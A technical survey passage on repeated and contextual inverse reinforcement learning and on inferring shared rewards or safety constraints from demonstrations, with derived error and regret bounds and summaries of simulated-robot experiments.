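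$$H=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(12/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil,$$

which is 48 steps for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The volume argument from Theorem 2 then allows at most $2d(d+1)\ln(12\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$ cuts, where $d$ is now the number of states.

Theorem 5 multiplies the number of cuts by the size of a batch. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of errors is at most of the order of

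$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

leaving out a smaller logarithmic factor.

### How large a batch has to be

The size of a batch comes from Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms can drift. The terms may depend on earlier ones, as long as each averages zero given what came before. If no term is larger than $b$, the sum of $n$ terms stays within $b\sqrt{2n\ln(2/\delta')}$ except with probability $\delta'$. In this proof $b = 4$, and the sum has to stay within $n\varepsilon/3$. Therefore

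$$4\sqrt{2n\ln(2/\delta')}\le \frac{n\varepsilon}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{288\ln(2/\delta')}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

To cover every batch, $\delta'$ has to be $\delta$ divided by the number of cuts.

The theorem as printed, in both the preprint and the NIPS proceedings, has a much smaller batch, with a logarithm divided by $32\varepsilon^2$. For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives batches of 34 errors, while Azuma's inequality requires about 313,000. With 34 errors, the inequality allows the average to be off by 3.2, but the proof needs it to be off by less than 0.034.

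The wrong constant doesn't change how the bound grows with $d$ and $\varepsilon$, but it greatly changes the bound's value. With the corrected batch size, 1,307 cuts allow about $4\times10^8$ errors. At one error a minute, day and night, the person would be giving demonstrations for nearly 800 years. The theorem therefore proves that an agent can learn from noisy demonstrations, but it gives little indication of how many a real agent would need.

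### When the concerns depend on the context

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, applied the ellipsoid method to a setting where the reward depends on circumstances the agent can observe, called the context. Their main example is medicine, where the right target blood pressure may depend on a patient's age and weight.

The context is a vector $q$ of $m$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Each state has $k$ features, and the reward is

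$$r(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_i\,W^*_{ij}\,\phi_j(s),$$

where $\phi_j(s)$ is the $j$-th feature. The agent has to learn the $mk$ weights in the table $W^*$. If it knew them, it could act well in a context it had never met.

For a given context, the value of a policy is still a dot product between unknown weights and a known vector, so the proof of Theorem 2 needs few changes. Belogolovsky and colleagues show that the agent falls short by more than $\varepsilon$ in at most

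$$2mk(mk+1)\ln\frac{4k\sqrt{mk}}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

rounds, even if an adversary picks the contexts. The factor $1-\gamma$ appears because they don't rescale values by it. They also prove a version for single trajectories, which allows the expert's weights to vary slightly from one demonstration to the next. Its batch size follows the same use of Azuma's inequality, with a constant of 512 in the numerator. The constant differs from 288 because they allow a quarter of $\varepsilon$ for chance instead of a third, which supports the correction to Theorem 5.

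In the contextual model, the whole reward is unknown, and the agent has to learn from demonstrations how every weight changes with the context. An agent driving an ambulance, for example, would have to learn how much speed matters. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning instead adds a known task reward to a fixed background reward. The urgency could be part of the task reward, and the agent would only have to learn the concerns that an ambulance driver shares with everyone else.

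On the other hand, a fixed $\theta^*$ can't represent a person who minds boxing in the neighbour's car by day but not at three in the morning, unless the time of day is part of the state. The two models can be combined by letting the background reward depend on the context and adding a known task reward $R$. The task reward still cancels in the proof, but the agent has more weights to learn. With ten concerns and a context of three numbers, there are 30, and the limit for the centroid method rises from 80 surprises to about 241.

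### What the contextual experiments found

Belogolovsky and colleagues compared the ellipsoid method with two descent methods, which adjust the estimated weights in small steps. They tested all three on a simulated three-lane road, where the context determined how much the driver cared about speed, collisions and staying on the road. All three methods eventually matched the expert's value. The descent methods needed fewer demonstrations, although the ellipsoid method has the better theoretical guarantee for exact demonstrations as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

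The comparison was slightly uneven, because the descent methods reused all earlier demonstrations while the ellipsoid method used each one once. But an agent can store demonstrations, so using each one only once is a real disadvantage of the ellipsoid method.

The other experiments used a sepsis simulator built from hospital records. A descent method that learned from single 40-step trajectories came within 0.5 per cent of the relative value achieved by one that was given the expert's exact averages. This suggests that noise matters far less in practice than the batch sizes imply, at least when the simulated expert fits the model.

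Belogolovsky and colleagues then used records of 14,591 real courses of treatment to predict which of five dose ranges a clinician would choose for drugs that raise blood pressure. A neural network that mapped the context to a reward predicted 84 per cent of the choices in the test data. Direct imitation predicted 73 per cent, and the linear model, the only one the theorems cover, predicted 45 per cent. These figures measure agreement with clinicians, not whether patients would have done better. The ellipsoid method wasn't part of the sepsis tests because it would have needed an expert to monitor the agent constantly.

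### Small steps instead of batches

A descent method doesn't need batches because noise in individual demonstrations largely cancels out over many small steps. Belogolovsky and colleagues point out that their method can learn from one trajectory per context, and that known results extend it to contexts chosen by an adversary.

The same idea works for repeated inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward. After each error, the agent moves its guess a small distance $\eta$ times the observed difference,

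$$c' = c+\eta(\hat z^*-z),$$

and then moves any entry outside the range from −1 to 1 back to the nearer end. None of these papers gives a limit on errors for this rule in the repeated setting, but it takes only a few lines to derive one.

The proof follows the squared distance between the guess and $\theta^*$. It starts at no more than $d$ if the first guess is 0, and it can't fall below 0. Each update changes it by at most

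$$-2\eta(\theta^*-c)\cdot(\hat z^*-z)+4\eta^2 .$$

Adding this up over $N$ errors, and choosing $\eta=\tfrac12\sqrt{d/N}$, gives

$$\sum(\theta^*-c)\cdot(\hat z^*-z)\le 2\sqrt{dN}.$$

But each error adds more than $\varepsilon$ to the sum on the left, apart from chance and the end of the demonstration after $H$ steps. With the same $H$ as before, stopping early costs at most $\varepsilon/6$ per error. By Azuma's inequality, chance lowers the sum by at most $4\sqrt{2N\ln(2/\delta)}$, except with probability $\delta$. The number of errors therefore satisfies

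$$N \le \frac{36}{25\,\varepsilon^2}\left(2\sqrt d+4\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}\right)^2 .$$

For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this limit is about 43,000, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the one in Theorem 5. The agent can calculate it in advance and use it to set $\eta$. The limit grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$, and the agent never has to ignore a demonstration while waiting for a batch to fill.

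At one error a minute, the demonstrations would now take a month, still far more than anyone would give. With exact demonstrations, the same argument gives a limit of $4d/\varepsilon^2$, or 4,000 surprises for ten unknown entries. The centroid method's limit is 80, so small steps are better only when the demonstrations are noisy.

### Adding up every loss

Counting surprises ignores any loss below the tolerance. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an agent that loses 0.09 in each of 1,000 tasks never surprises the person, but it loses 90 in total. Online inverse optimisation measures the total loss, or regret, instead.

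Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, study an agent that sees the available options in each round, chooses one, and then sees which one an expert would have chosen. It never learns how much it lost, or even whether the loss exceeded a tolerance. As in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the expert's choice depends on a vector that the agent doesn't know.

Small steps give a first bound on total loss. If the agent picks $x$ because it is best for $c+R$, and the expert would have picked $x^*$, the agent loses at most $(\theta^*-c)\cdot(x^*-x)$. By the last calculation, these amounts add up to at most $2\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ tasks. Bärmann and colleagues used the same kind of argument in 2017 to get a bound of order $\sqrt T$.

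To do better over a long series of tasks, the agent has to learn from the mistakes that cause large losses. Besbes and colleagues first consider an agent that makes the guess that minimises the largest possible loss in the next round. This guess is best if only one round is left, but it may lie on the edge of the set of possible vectors. An adversary can then offer two options that look almost equally good to the agent. The agent picks the wrong one and suffers a substantial loss, but the expert's choice rules out only a very small part of the set. The adversary can repeat this, so the total loss grows in proportion to $T$.

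The solution is to surround the possible vectors with a cone whose cross-section is an ellipsoid and use the cone's axis as the guess, so that every cut goes through the middle. The agent skips a cut if the cone is already so narrow in the relevant direction that the loss can't have been more than $d/T$. It can work this out from the cone, so it doesn't need to be told whether the loss was large.

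If the possible vectors initially fit in a round cone whose sides make an angle $\alpha$ of less than 90 degrees with its axis, the total loss is at most of order $d^2\ln(T\tan\alpha)$. Without this knowledge, the agent builds up the cone one dimension at a time, and the bound is of order $d^4\ln T$. In simulations of a shopper choosing among ten goods on a budget, the cone method had a lower total loss over 1,000 rounds than two methods with $\sqrt T$ bounds.

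Gollapudi and colleagues' centroid method, which adds a small margin around the possible vectors, has a bound of order $d\ln T$. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* achieves a bound of the same order with online Newton steps, a refined version of small steps. The computing time per round doesn't grow with $T$.

### Which bounds survive a known task reward

The small-step bound holds for any task reward $R$, because $R$ cancels in the comparison between the agent's choice and the expert's. The centroid and Newton bounds also depend only on the difference between the two choices, so they hold for any task reward too.

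The cone method needs a different argument, because it learns only the direction of a vector and not its length. The task reward can be treated as one more entry:

$$(\theta^*+R)\cdot x=(\theta^*,1)\cdot(x,\;R\cdot x).$$

The unknown vector is now $(\theta^*,1)$, and its known last entry supplies the missing scale. Since the other entries lie between −1 and 1, the vector is within $\arctan\sqrt d$ of the last axis (72 degrees for $d=10$). The possible vectors therefore fit in a cone, so the agent gets the better bound, of order $(d+1)^2\ln(T\sqrt d)$, instead of the one with $d^4$. However, Besbes and colleagues assume that the options differ by a limited amount. Large task rewards break this limit unless the agent rescales the problem, and rescaling makes the bound grow with the size of the task rewards.

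A limit on surprises also bounds the total loss. With the centroid method, no single loss can exceed 4, however large the task reward. If $M$ is the limit on surprises, the total loss over $T$ tasks is at most $\varepsilon T+4M$. Setting $\varepsilon=1/T$ makes this bound about $1+8.7\,d\ln(4T)$. For $d=10$, the bound is 724 after 1,000 tasks and about 1,330 after a million. The corresponding bounds for small steps are 200 and 6,325. The centroid method has the better guarantee only after about 25,000 tasks, and its guarantee requires the person to notice losses as small as $1/T$.

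| Method | What the agent sees | Order of total loss | Computing time | With a known task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Expert's choice in every task | $\sqrt{dT}$ | One plan and one step per task | Same bound |
| Cones, possible vectors within a cone | Expert's choice in every task | $d^2\ln(T\tan\alpha)$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ | Applies with $d+1$ entries |
| Cones, no prior knowledge | Expert's choice in every task | $d^4\ln T$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $T$ | Not needed |
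| Centroid with a margin | Expert's choice in every task | $d\ln T$ | Per task, grows with $T$ | Same bound |
| Online Newton steps | Expert's choice in every task | $d\ln T$ | Per task, doesn't grow with $T$ | Same bound |
| Centroid after surprises | Expert's choice after a loss above $1/T$ | $d\ln T$ | New centroid only after a surprise | Same bound |

A bound on total loss also limits the number of surprises, since a total of $L$ can contain at most $L/\varepsilon$ losses above $\varepsilon$. But all of these bounds grow with $T$, so they can't replace Theorem 2, whose limit stays the same for any number of tasks.

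The first five methods also need the expert's choice in every task. A navigation service can observe this without asking, because the driver takes some route anyway. An assistant that parks the car would have to ask the person each time to show where they would have parked, even when it had chosen the right space.

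## Learning the shared part from a fixed set of demonstrations

Sometimes the agent has only a fixed set of recordings in which the person carries out several tasks. It knows the task reward for each recording, but it can't choose further tasks or request another demonstration.

In the car park, suppose one recording shows the person driving to space B when the task favoured A by 0.2, and another shows them taking A on the wet day, when the task favoured A by 0.6. The background reward then favours B by between 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent can't set a task in between to narrow the range. How much it learns depends on which tasks were recorded.

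A strict rule against boxing in the neighbour would explain the first drive but not the second. In much of the research on fixed demonstrations, the agent nevertheless looks for strict rules, or constraints, instead of an added reward. This choice affects what the agent can learn and how it behaves in a new task.

### Limits and prices

Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the total of $f$ that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect in a run of $T$ steps. With an added reward term, the agent maximises $J(\pi,R+\theta^*)$, as in the repeated setting. With a constraint, it solves

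$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\delta .$$

The cost function $c$ sets how much each state or action counts towards the limit $\delta$. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained MDP.

If a kitchen robot has a strict limit of zero broken plates, no task reward can make it break one on purpose. If each broken plate instead carries a penalty of 5, the robot will break one whenever doing so gains it more than 5 in task reward. To prevent this, the penalty has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by breaking a plate in a future task.

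However, a limit of 0 on the expected number of broken plates forbids carrying plates at all, because anyone who carries them will drop one now and then. With the penalty, a 1 in 1,000 risk of breaking a plate lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.005, and the robot will usually accept that to clear the table.

Wasting electricity is harder to express as a limit. A limit of zero would stop the robot from switching on a light. With a limit of two units a day, the robot has no reason to save the second unit, and it can't use a third to stop the food in the freezer from spoiling. A penalty in the reward for each unit used deals with both cases. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, prefer an added reward because they want to discourage waste without forbidding use.

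Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that there isn't always a penalty that can replace a limit shared by several tasks, even if the agent knows the task rewards.

For example, suppose a person may run a heater at most half the time, and running it all the time is worth 0.2 in one task and 0.8 in another. In both tasks, the person runs it exactly half the time. An agent with a penalty for heating instead of a limit would do best to run the heater always or never, unless the penalty exactly cancelled the gain. To match the person, the agent would need a penalty of 0.2 in the first task and 0.8 in the second. Even then, every amount of heating would be equally good, so the agent might leave the heater on all day.

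A limit therefore acts like a price that changes from task to task. The usual algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning finds this price, $\lambda$, by trial and error. It finds the best policy for the reward $R-\lambda c$, checks the cost, and adjusts the price by a small step $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J(\pi,c)-\delta)\}.$$

In the first heater task, the agent runs the heater all the time while $\lambda$ is below 0.2, which pushes $\lambda$ up. When $\lambda$ is above 0.2, the agent keeps the heater off, and $\lambda$ falls again. The algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it tried. In this task, the mixture runs the heater about half the time.

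### Inferring a constraint from one task

If an expert making toast walks around a stack of plates when the quickest route goes through it, the plates are probably off limits. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They use the term inverse constraint learning for the problem of finding what an expert avoids even though doing it would bring task reward.

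The algorithm is a game between two players, both of them programs. The policy player looks for task reward, and the constraint player looks for a cost function under which the policy player does worse than the expert. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, the game is

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[J(\pi_E,R-\lambda c)-J(\pi,R-\lambda c)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of cost functions the agent considers possible, which must include the true one, $c^*$. The players take turns:

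1. The policy player finds the policy with the most task reward among those that cost no more than the expert's under the current $c$.
2. The constraint player compares every policy found so far with the expert's. It picks the $c$ that charges those policies the most extra cost, with an adjustment that keeps its choice from swinging too much between rounds.
3. After the last round, the agent keeps the constraint that works best on data it had set aside.

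In the toast example, the first policy takes the agent straight through the plates. The constraint player then penalizes going through them, and the next policy takes the agent around them.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper says that in at least one round the policy satisfies

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,R)\ge J(\pi_E,R).$$

The number $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, or how much better it would have done per round by picking the best single constraint from the start. With standard algorithms, this regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

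For the first inequality, suppose the policies kept violating $c^*$ more than the expert does. The constraint player would have done much better by picking $c^*$ in every round, so its regret would be large. The second inequality holds because the limit in each round is the expert's own cost, which means the policy player could always have copied the expert. Its best policy therefore earns at least as much as the expert's.

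With $T=100$ and $\bar\epsilon=0.01$, the agent incurs at most one unit of cost more than the expert. The theorem compares the agent only with the expert, so the expert doesn't have to be optimal, and if the expert breaks plates, the agent may break as many.

### Why the agent needs several tasks

The theorem covers only the task in the recordings, and the constraint may be useless for another task. The policy player usually explores, so it visits every part of the kitchen now and then, while an expert making toast never opens the fridge. The easiest way for the constraint player to tell them apart is to forbid everything the expert didn't do, including opening the fridge. This does no harm when the task is making toast, but it prevents a robot from fetching milk.

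Kim and colleagues therefore combine recordings from $K$ tasks in the same environment, each with its own known reward $R_k$:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_E^k,R_k-\lambda^k c)-J(\pi^k,R_k-\lambda^k c)\Big].$$

All the tasks share $c$, but each has its own $\lambda^k$, so the agent can give $c$ a weight of 0.2 in one heater task and 0.8 in the other. The result about shared penalties therefore doesn't apply. In each round, the agent solves $K$ constrained problems with a limit of 0, and the constraint player pools the results. The constraint player considers only cost functions that every recorded expert satisfies. One recording of the expert fetching milk is enough to allow the fridge. The plates stay forbidden because nobody walks through them in any recording.

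With enough tasks, the agent might recover $c^*$ itself, and Lemma 3.2 in the paper gives a geometric condition for this. The cost of a policy is the dot product of $c^*$ and the policy's occupancy, which here has one entry for each state-action pair. Policies whose cost is exactly at the limit therefore lie on a flat surface. Fixing a flat surface in $d$ dimensions takes $d$ points, so the lemma requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and none may be a mixture of the others. With 100 states and four actions, this means 400 experts. The constraint must also prevent each expert from earning a higher task reward.

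The condition is even harder to meet because the lemma also requires each expert's occupancy to lie in the interior of the set of possible occupancies, so that the expert could change it slightly in any direction. If some small change brought more reward without increasing the cost $c^*$, the expert wouldn't be optimal. The expert can therefore be optimal only if the task reward is a multiple of $c^*$, apart from differences that never affect a comparison between policies. Every task would have to reward the expert for exactly what the constraint forbids. An agent that knew the task reward could then work out the constraint from a single task.

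Kim and colleagues themselves regard identification as too strong a goal, because an agent doesn't need to know the cost of places it will never have a reason to visit. Their second condition is statistical. If the recorded tasks and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution, Theorem 3.5 says that, with probability at least $1-\delta'$, the agent's average results on new tasks satisfy

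$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\big]\le(\bar\epsilon+3\epsilon)\,T,\qquad \mathbb E\big[J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_E,R)\big]\ge-2\epsilon T .$$

The number of recorded tasks needed grows with $\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta')/\epsilon^2$. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of $T^2$, which is unnecessary because $\epsilon$ measures the error per step.) The theorem assumes that the experts satisfy the true constraint on average and that each candidate has at least one policy that satisfies it.

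With 1,000 candidate cost functions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof requires about 2,100 tasks. For tasks of 100 steps, the guarantee then allows the agent's average cost to exceed the expert's by 30 units, even with no regret. The guarantee is also an average over tasks, so if one task in 1,000 involves plates, an agent that breaks them every time hardly changes the average. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper holds for any sequence of tasks, but only because the person steps in after each surprise.

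### Results with simulated robots

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated walking robot called the ant. The ant was rewarded for moving forward, and the constraint was either a speed limit or a line it wasn't allowed to cross. The agent was given 20 recordings of a simulated expert and told which few measurements the constraint depended on.

After ten rounds, the learned speed limit was off by 0.006, and the error in the line was zero to three decimal places. In both tests the agent earned more task reward than the expert. It broke the true constraint less than the expert did in the position test but slightly more in the speed test. When the expert's actions contained random errors, the agent didn't recover the constraint exactly, though it still earned more than the expert and was about as safe.

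The multi-task test used a maze with walls that the ant could walk through at a penalty of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal on the right-hand side. With recordings from only one task, a neural network learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then averaging the ten, or taking the strictest value in each place, didn't work either. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls.

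In this test, the policies matched the expert's reward and safety after one round, and the agent never had to try out the real walls. But the agent had recordings for all ten goals, so the test didn't measure how it would do on a new goal.

### What other methods have to know

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2020), Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay present a method that samples, for each recording, trajectories that would have earned more task reward than the expert's. If the expert was optimal, each of these trajectories must break the constraint somewhere. The method then looks for a constraint that all of them break and the expert's recordings satisfy.

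Kim and colleagues report that in the ant tests this method got the position constraint wrong by 0.311 and broke the true constraint far more than the expert did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had to replace both of the method's main steps. They searched over policies because sampling over trajectories of more than 1,000 steps wasn't feasible, and they used regression in place of the exact solver.

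Lindner and colleagues assume that the constraints are limits on weighted sums of known features, such as broken plates and units of electricity. If two policies respect such limits, so does any policy whose feature totals lie between theirs. The agent therefore treats a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the recorded totals, which means they lie in the convex hull of those totals. It does this without looking for the reason behind the expert's behaviour.

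Suppose one expert breaks no plates and uses one unit of electricity, and another breaks none and uses three. The agent may do anything that breaks no plates and uses between one and three units. It may not use half a unit, because nothing in the recordings shows that this is safe.

This method doesn't need the task rewards, and the experts only have to be safe. But it may take many demonstrations to cover the safe set. Lindner and colleagues' formula gives the number needed to show every corner of that set, which is about 15,200 if the set has 100 corners and the accepted chance of failure is 5 per cent.

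If the features are the state-action pairs themselves, Kim and colleagues are right that the agent can only replay what experts have done and may do very badly in a new task. With a few general features, the agent can behave in new ways as long as its feature totals stay inside the hull. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, the agent learned constraints that carried over safely to different tasks and environments.

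| Method | Task rewards | Transition rules | Constraints it can find | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou, Berenson and Ozay | Known | Known | A known family with unknown parameters | Optimal, or short of it by a known amount |
| Kim and colleagues | Known | A simulator is enough | Any in the chosen class, including neural networks | As safe as the agent should be |
| Lindner and colleagues | Not needed | Not needed | Limits on sums of known features | Safe |

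### Learning a shared reward term

Glazer and colleagues split the reward as in the repeated setting and call the shared part the common-sense reward. For example, a household robot should close cupboard doors and handle delicate objects with care, whatever chore it is doing.

Their method builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's while the agent learns to fool it. For task $t$, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the expert is

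$$D_t(s,a,s')=\frac{\exp\big(f(s,a,s')+R_t(s,a,s')\big)}{\exp\big(f(s,a,s')+R_t(s,a,s')\big)+\pi_t(a\mid s)} .$$

The function $f$ is a neural network that all the tasks share, while each task has its own policy $\pi_t$. Because the known $R_t$ is already in the formula, $f$ only has to account for what the task reward doesn't explain. For each task in turn, the algorithm updates $f$ and then trains that task's policy on $R_t+f$. While learning $f$, it gives $f$ little weight until the policy is reasonably good at the task, since an untrained network would mostly add noise.

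The tests used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or reaching past a wall. Glazer and colleagues invented two common-sense rewards for it. One was highest when the hand moved at a speed of 0.8, and the other was highest when the total size of the arm's commands was 3. Neither was related to the task, so both should have been easy to transfer.

In the first test, the agent learned a reward from recordings of one expert doing one task with one target. It moved at the right speed while it was learning. But when Glazer and colleagues used the finished reward to train a new agent from scratch, the new agent didn't move at the right speed, even with the same task and target. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was only 0.18.

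This failure arises partly because, by the end of training, the discriminator only has to distinguish the expert from an agent that already behaves much like the expert. A new agent starts out behaving quite differently, and nothing ensures that $f$ will guide it from there.

The expert supplied 60,000 trajectories, so a shortage of data was not the problem. A person recording one a minute, day and night, would need about six weeks to produce that many.

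The second test used five targets for each task and 10,000 expert trajectories for each target, or 50,000 in total. This time, a reward learned from the wall-reaching task worked for new agents. With new targets for the same task, they moved at 0.93 of the right speed. The important difference from the first test is the variety of targets. A drawer in five positions is still the same task, but $f$ can no longer depend on details of one position.

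The improvement didn't carry over to other tasks. On four others, the same learned reward gave between 0.25 and 0.43 of the right speed. In a later test, an agent trained on the task reward alone reached 0.40, so a reward learned from one task seems to have had little or no useful effect on others.

In the last test, the experts did six tasks with five targets each, and a new agent then learned a task that wasn't among them.

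| Reward for the agent in the unseen task | Speed (target 0.8) | Success | Command size (target 3) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Whole reward learned, without the split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

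The correlation between the learned reward and the true one rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. The agent in the last row didn't know the task reward and had to learn everything from demonstrations. It did worst even though its data included recordings of the new task.

These results support separating a known task reward from a shared one, and they show that the recorded tasks have to differ. But speed and command size are far simpler concerns than care with delicate objects. They also matter at every step of every recording, whereas plates rarely break, and never do in good demonstrations.

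### When a new task offers a larger temptation

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two forms in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One agent infers a cost function from an expert, and another infers a correction to the known task reward.

The correction is easier to learn than a cost function. For a given accuracy, the upper bound on the number of samples is smaller by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.9$. To infer a cost function, an agent has to work out which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, because only those must be forbidden. This takes many samples when the difference is small. The result agrees with earlier experiments in which learning a correction did no worse on standard tests.

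However, the correction is less safe in a new task. Suppose the expert could have gained 4 by breaking a plate and didn't. Any penalty above 4 explains this, so the agent may learn a penalty of 5. If breaking a plate gains 6 in a new task, the agent will break it. A cost function with a limit of 0 would still prevent this.

Yue and colleagues prove that a learned cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, whereas a change in the rewards or transition rules can cancel a correction. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had likewise argued that learned rewards transfer efficiently only if the method treats safety explicitly.

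Yue and colleagues consider a single expert in a single environment. With several known task rewards, the agent could rule out more of the small penalties, but only up to the largest gain in task reward that an expert passed up in the recordings. Glazer and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this problem, because their common-sense rewards concerned the style of movement and no task rewarded the agent for ignoring them.

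### When the robot or its surroundings change

A learned constraint may also be too broad. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that inverse constraint learning finds the set of states from which the expert could no longer prevent a failure, which is larger than the set in which the failure has already happened. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

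An expert who never breaks a plate also never lets one slide off the table, because it would then be too late to catch it. Recordings of safe behaviour therefore contain neither broken plates nor falling ones, and the agent can't tell which of the two the expert wanted to avoid. Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding the whole tube, meaning every state from which failure can no longer be avoided, leads to the same optimal policies as forbidding only the failure, as long as the transition rules stay the same.

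The tube depends on what the expert's body or machine can do. Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a round obstacle, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. When the vehicle could turn and change speed quickly, the learned constraint was close to the obstacle itself. When the vehicle was sluggish, the constraint also covered positions and headings from which the vehicle couldn't avoid a crash.

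An agent that learns from the sluggish vehicle and then drives the agile one will be too cautious, because it will avoid places from which it could easily steer away from the obstacle. Learning from a very agile vehicle doesn't cause this problem, because the tube is then hardly larger than the obstacle. An agent that moves from a moderately agile vehicle to a sluggish one will also be too cautious, because it adds the sluggish vehicle's safety margin to the one already in the learned constraint.

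In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the transition rules may change between tasks. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several sets of transition rules and forbidding only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. Villin and colleagues also rely on varied transition rules to transfer rewards, but their agent can choose its environments.

The broader constraint is useful if the machine stays the same, because it includes a warning that failure is close. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the multi-task algorithm to control barrier functions, which controllers use to keep a machine out of dangerous states.

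Some rules concern the order of events rather than single states. A cost for each state can't express "turn off the hob before leaving" unless the state records whether the hob is on. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns such rules as logical constraints. In its tests, the agent applies what it has learned to new, randomly generated environments, ten for one task and four for each of two others.

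### Learning from safe recordings alone

Many methods for learning constraints let the agent explore, which may cause harm. Others use recordings of unsafe behaviour, which somebody has to produce. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid both problems by confining unsafe behaviour to a learned model.

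The agent fits a model of the transition rules to the expert's recordings. It then takes a short stretch of a recording, changes the actions slightly and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the changed version would have earned more task reward, including the estimated value of its final state, the agent assumes the changed version broke the constraint. It trains a neural network to give these changed stretches a high cost, while keeping the expert's own behaviour within the limit.

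In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned unsafe area and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method, ICSDICE, which also had recordings that could include unsafe behaviour. In five tests with simulated walking robots, their method reduced the time spent breaking the constraint by 35 to 97 per cent. In one test with a simulated ant-shaped robot, the number of unsafe steps per 1,000 fell from 87.5 to 2.8, while the task reward fell by about a tenth.

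These results came from 50,000 recorded steps per robot, and ICSDICE used another 200,000. When Zhang and colleagues told the agent what kind of constraint to look for, such as a limit on how far forward or back the robot may go, it needed only one trajectory. In a test with a two-legged runner, the agent estimated the limit at −2.98, close to the true value of −3.

The approach depends on the expert being optimal for the known task reward. For an ant with a similar limit, the recordings were further from optimal, and the agent estimated the limit as −2.05 instead of −3. Real people may be even further from optimal. If someone always takes the long way round the kitchen out of habit, the agent will infer that the short way is forbidden.

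## Starting with prior knowledge

Zhang and colleagues' agent needed only one trajectory after they told it what kind of constraint to look for. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the prior set $\Theta_0$ represents this sort of knowledge. It contains every background reward the agent considers possible before its first task. The limits on surprises given so far assume the agent knows only that each entry of the background reward lies between −1 and 1. A smaller prior set lowers those limits, as long as it contains the true background reward.

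### What a smaller prior set saves

If each of the $d$ entries has a range of width $w$ instead of 2, the volume argument behind the centroid method's limit of 80 surprises gives

$$M\le 2.18\,d\,\ln\frac{2w}{\varepsilon}.$$

The table shows the effect for a tolerance of 0.1. The ellipsoid column follows the proof in the NIPS paper but starts from a smaller ball.

| What the agent knows at the start | Limit with centroid | Limit with ellipsoid |
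|---|---|---|
| Ten entries, each between −1 and 1 | 80 | 1,065 |
| Ten entries, each within a known quarter of that range | 50 | 760 |
| Three entries matter, each between −1 and 1 | 24 | 102 |
| Three entries matter, and the agent knows their signs | 20 | 85 |

In the centroid column, halving the range of one entry reduces the number of surprises by about 1.5, and removing the entry reduces it by eight. To get down to 24 surprises while keeping all ten entries, the agent would have to know each one to within about 0.075. A correct list of what the person cares about therefore helps much more than rough estimates of how much they care about each thing.

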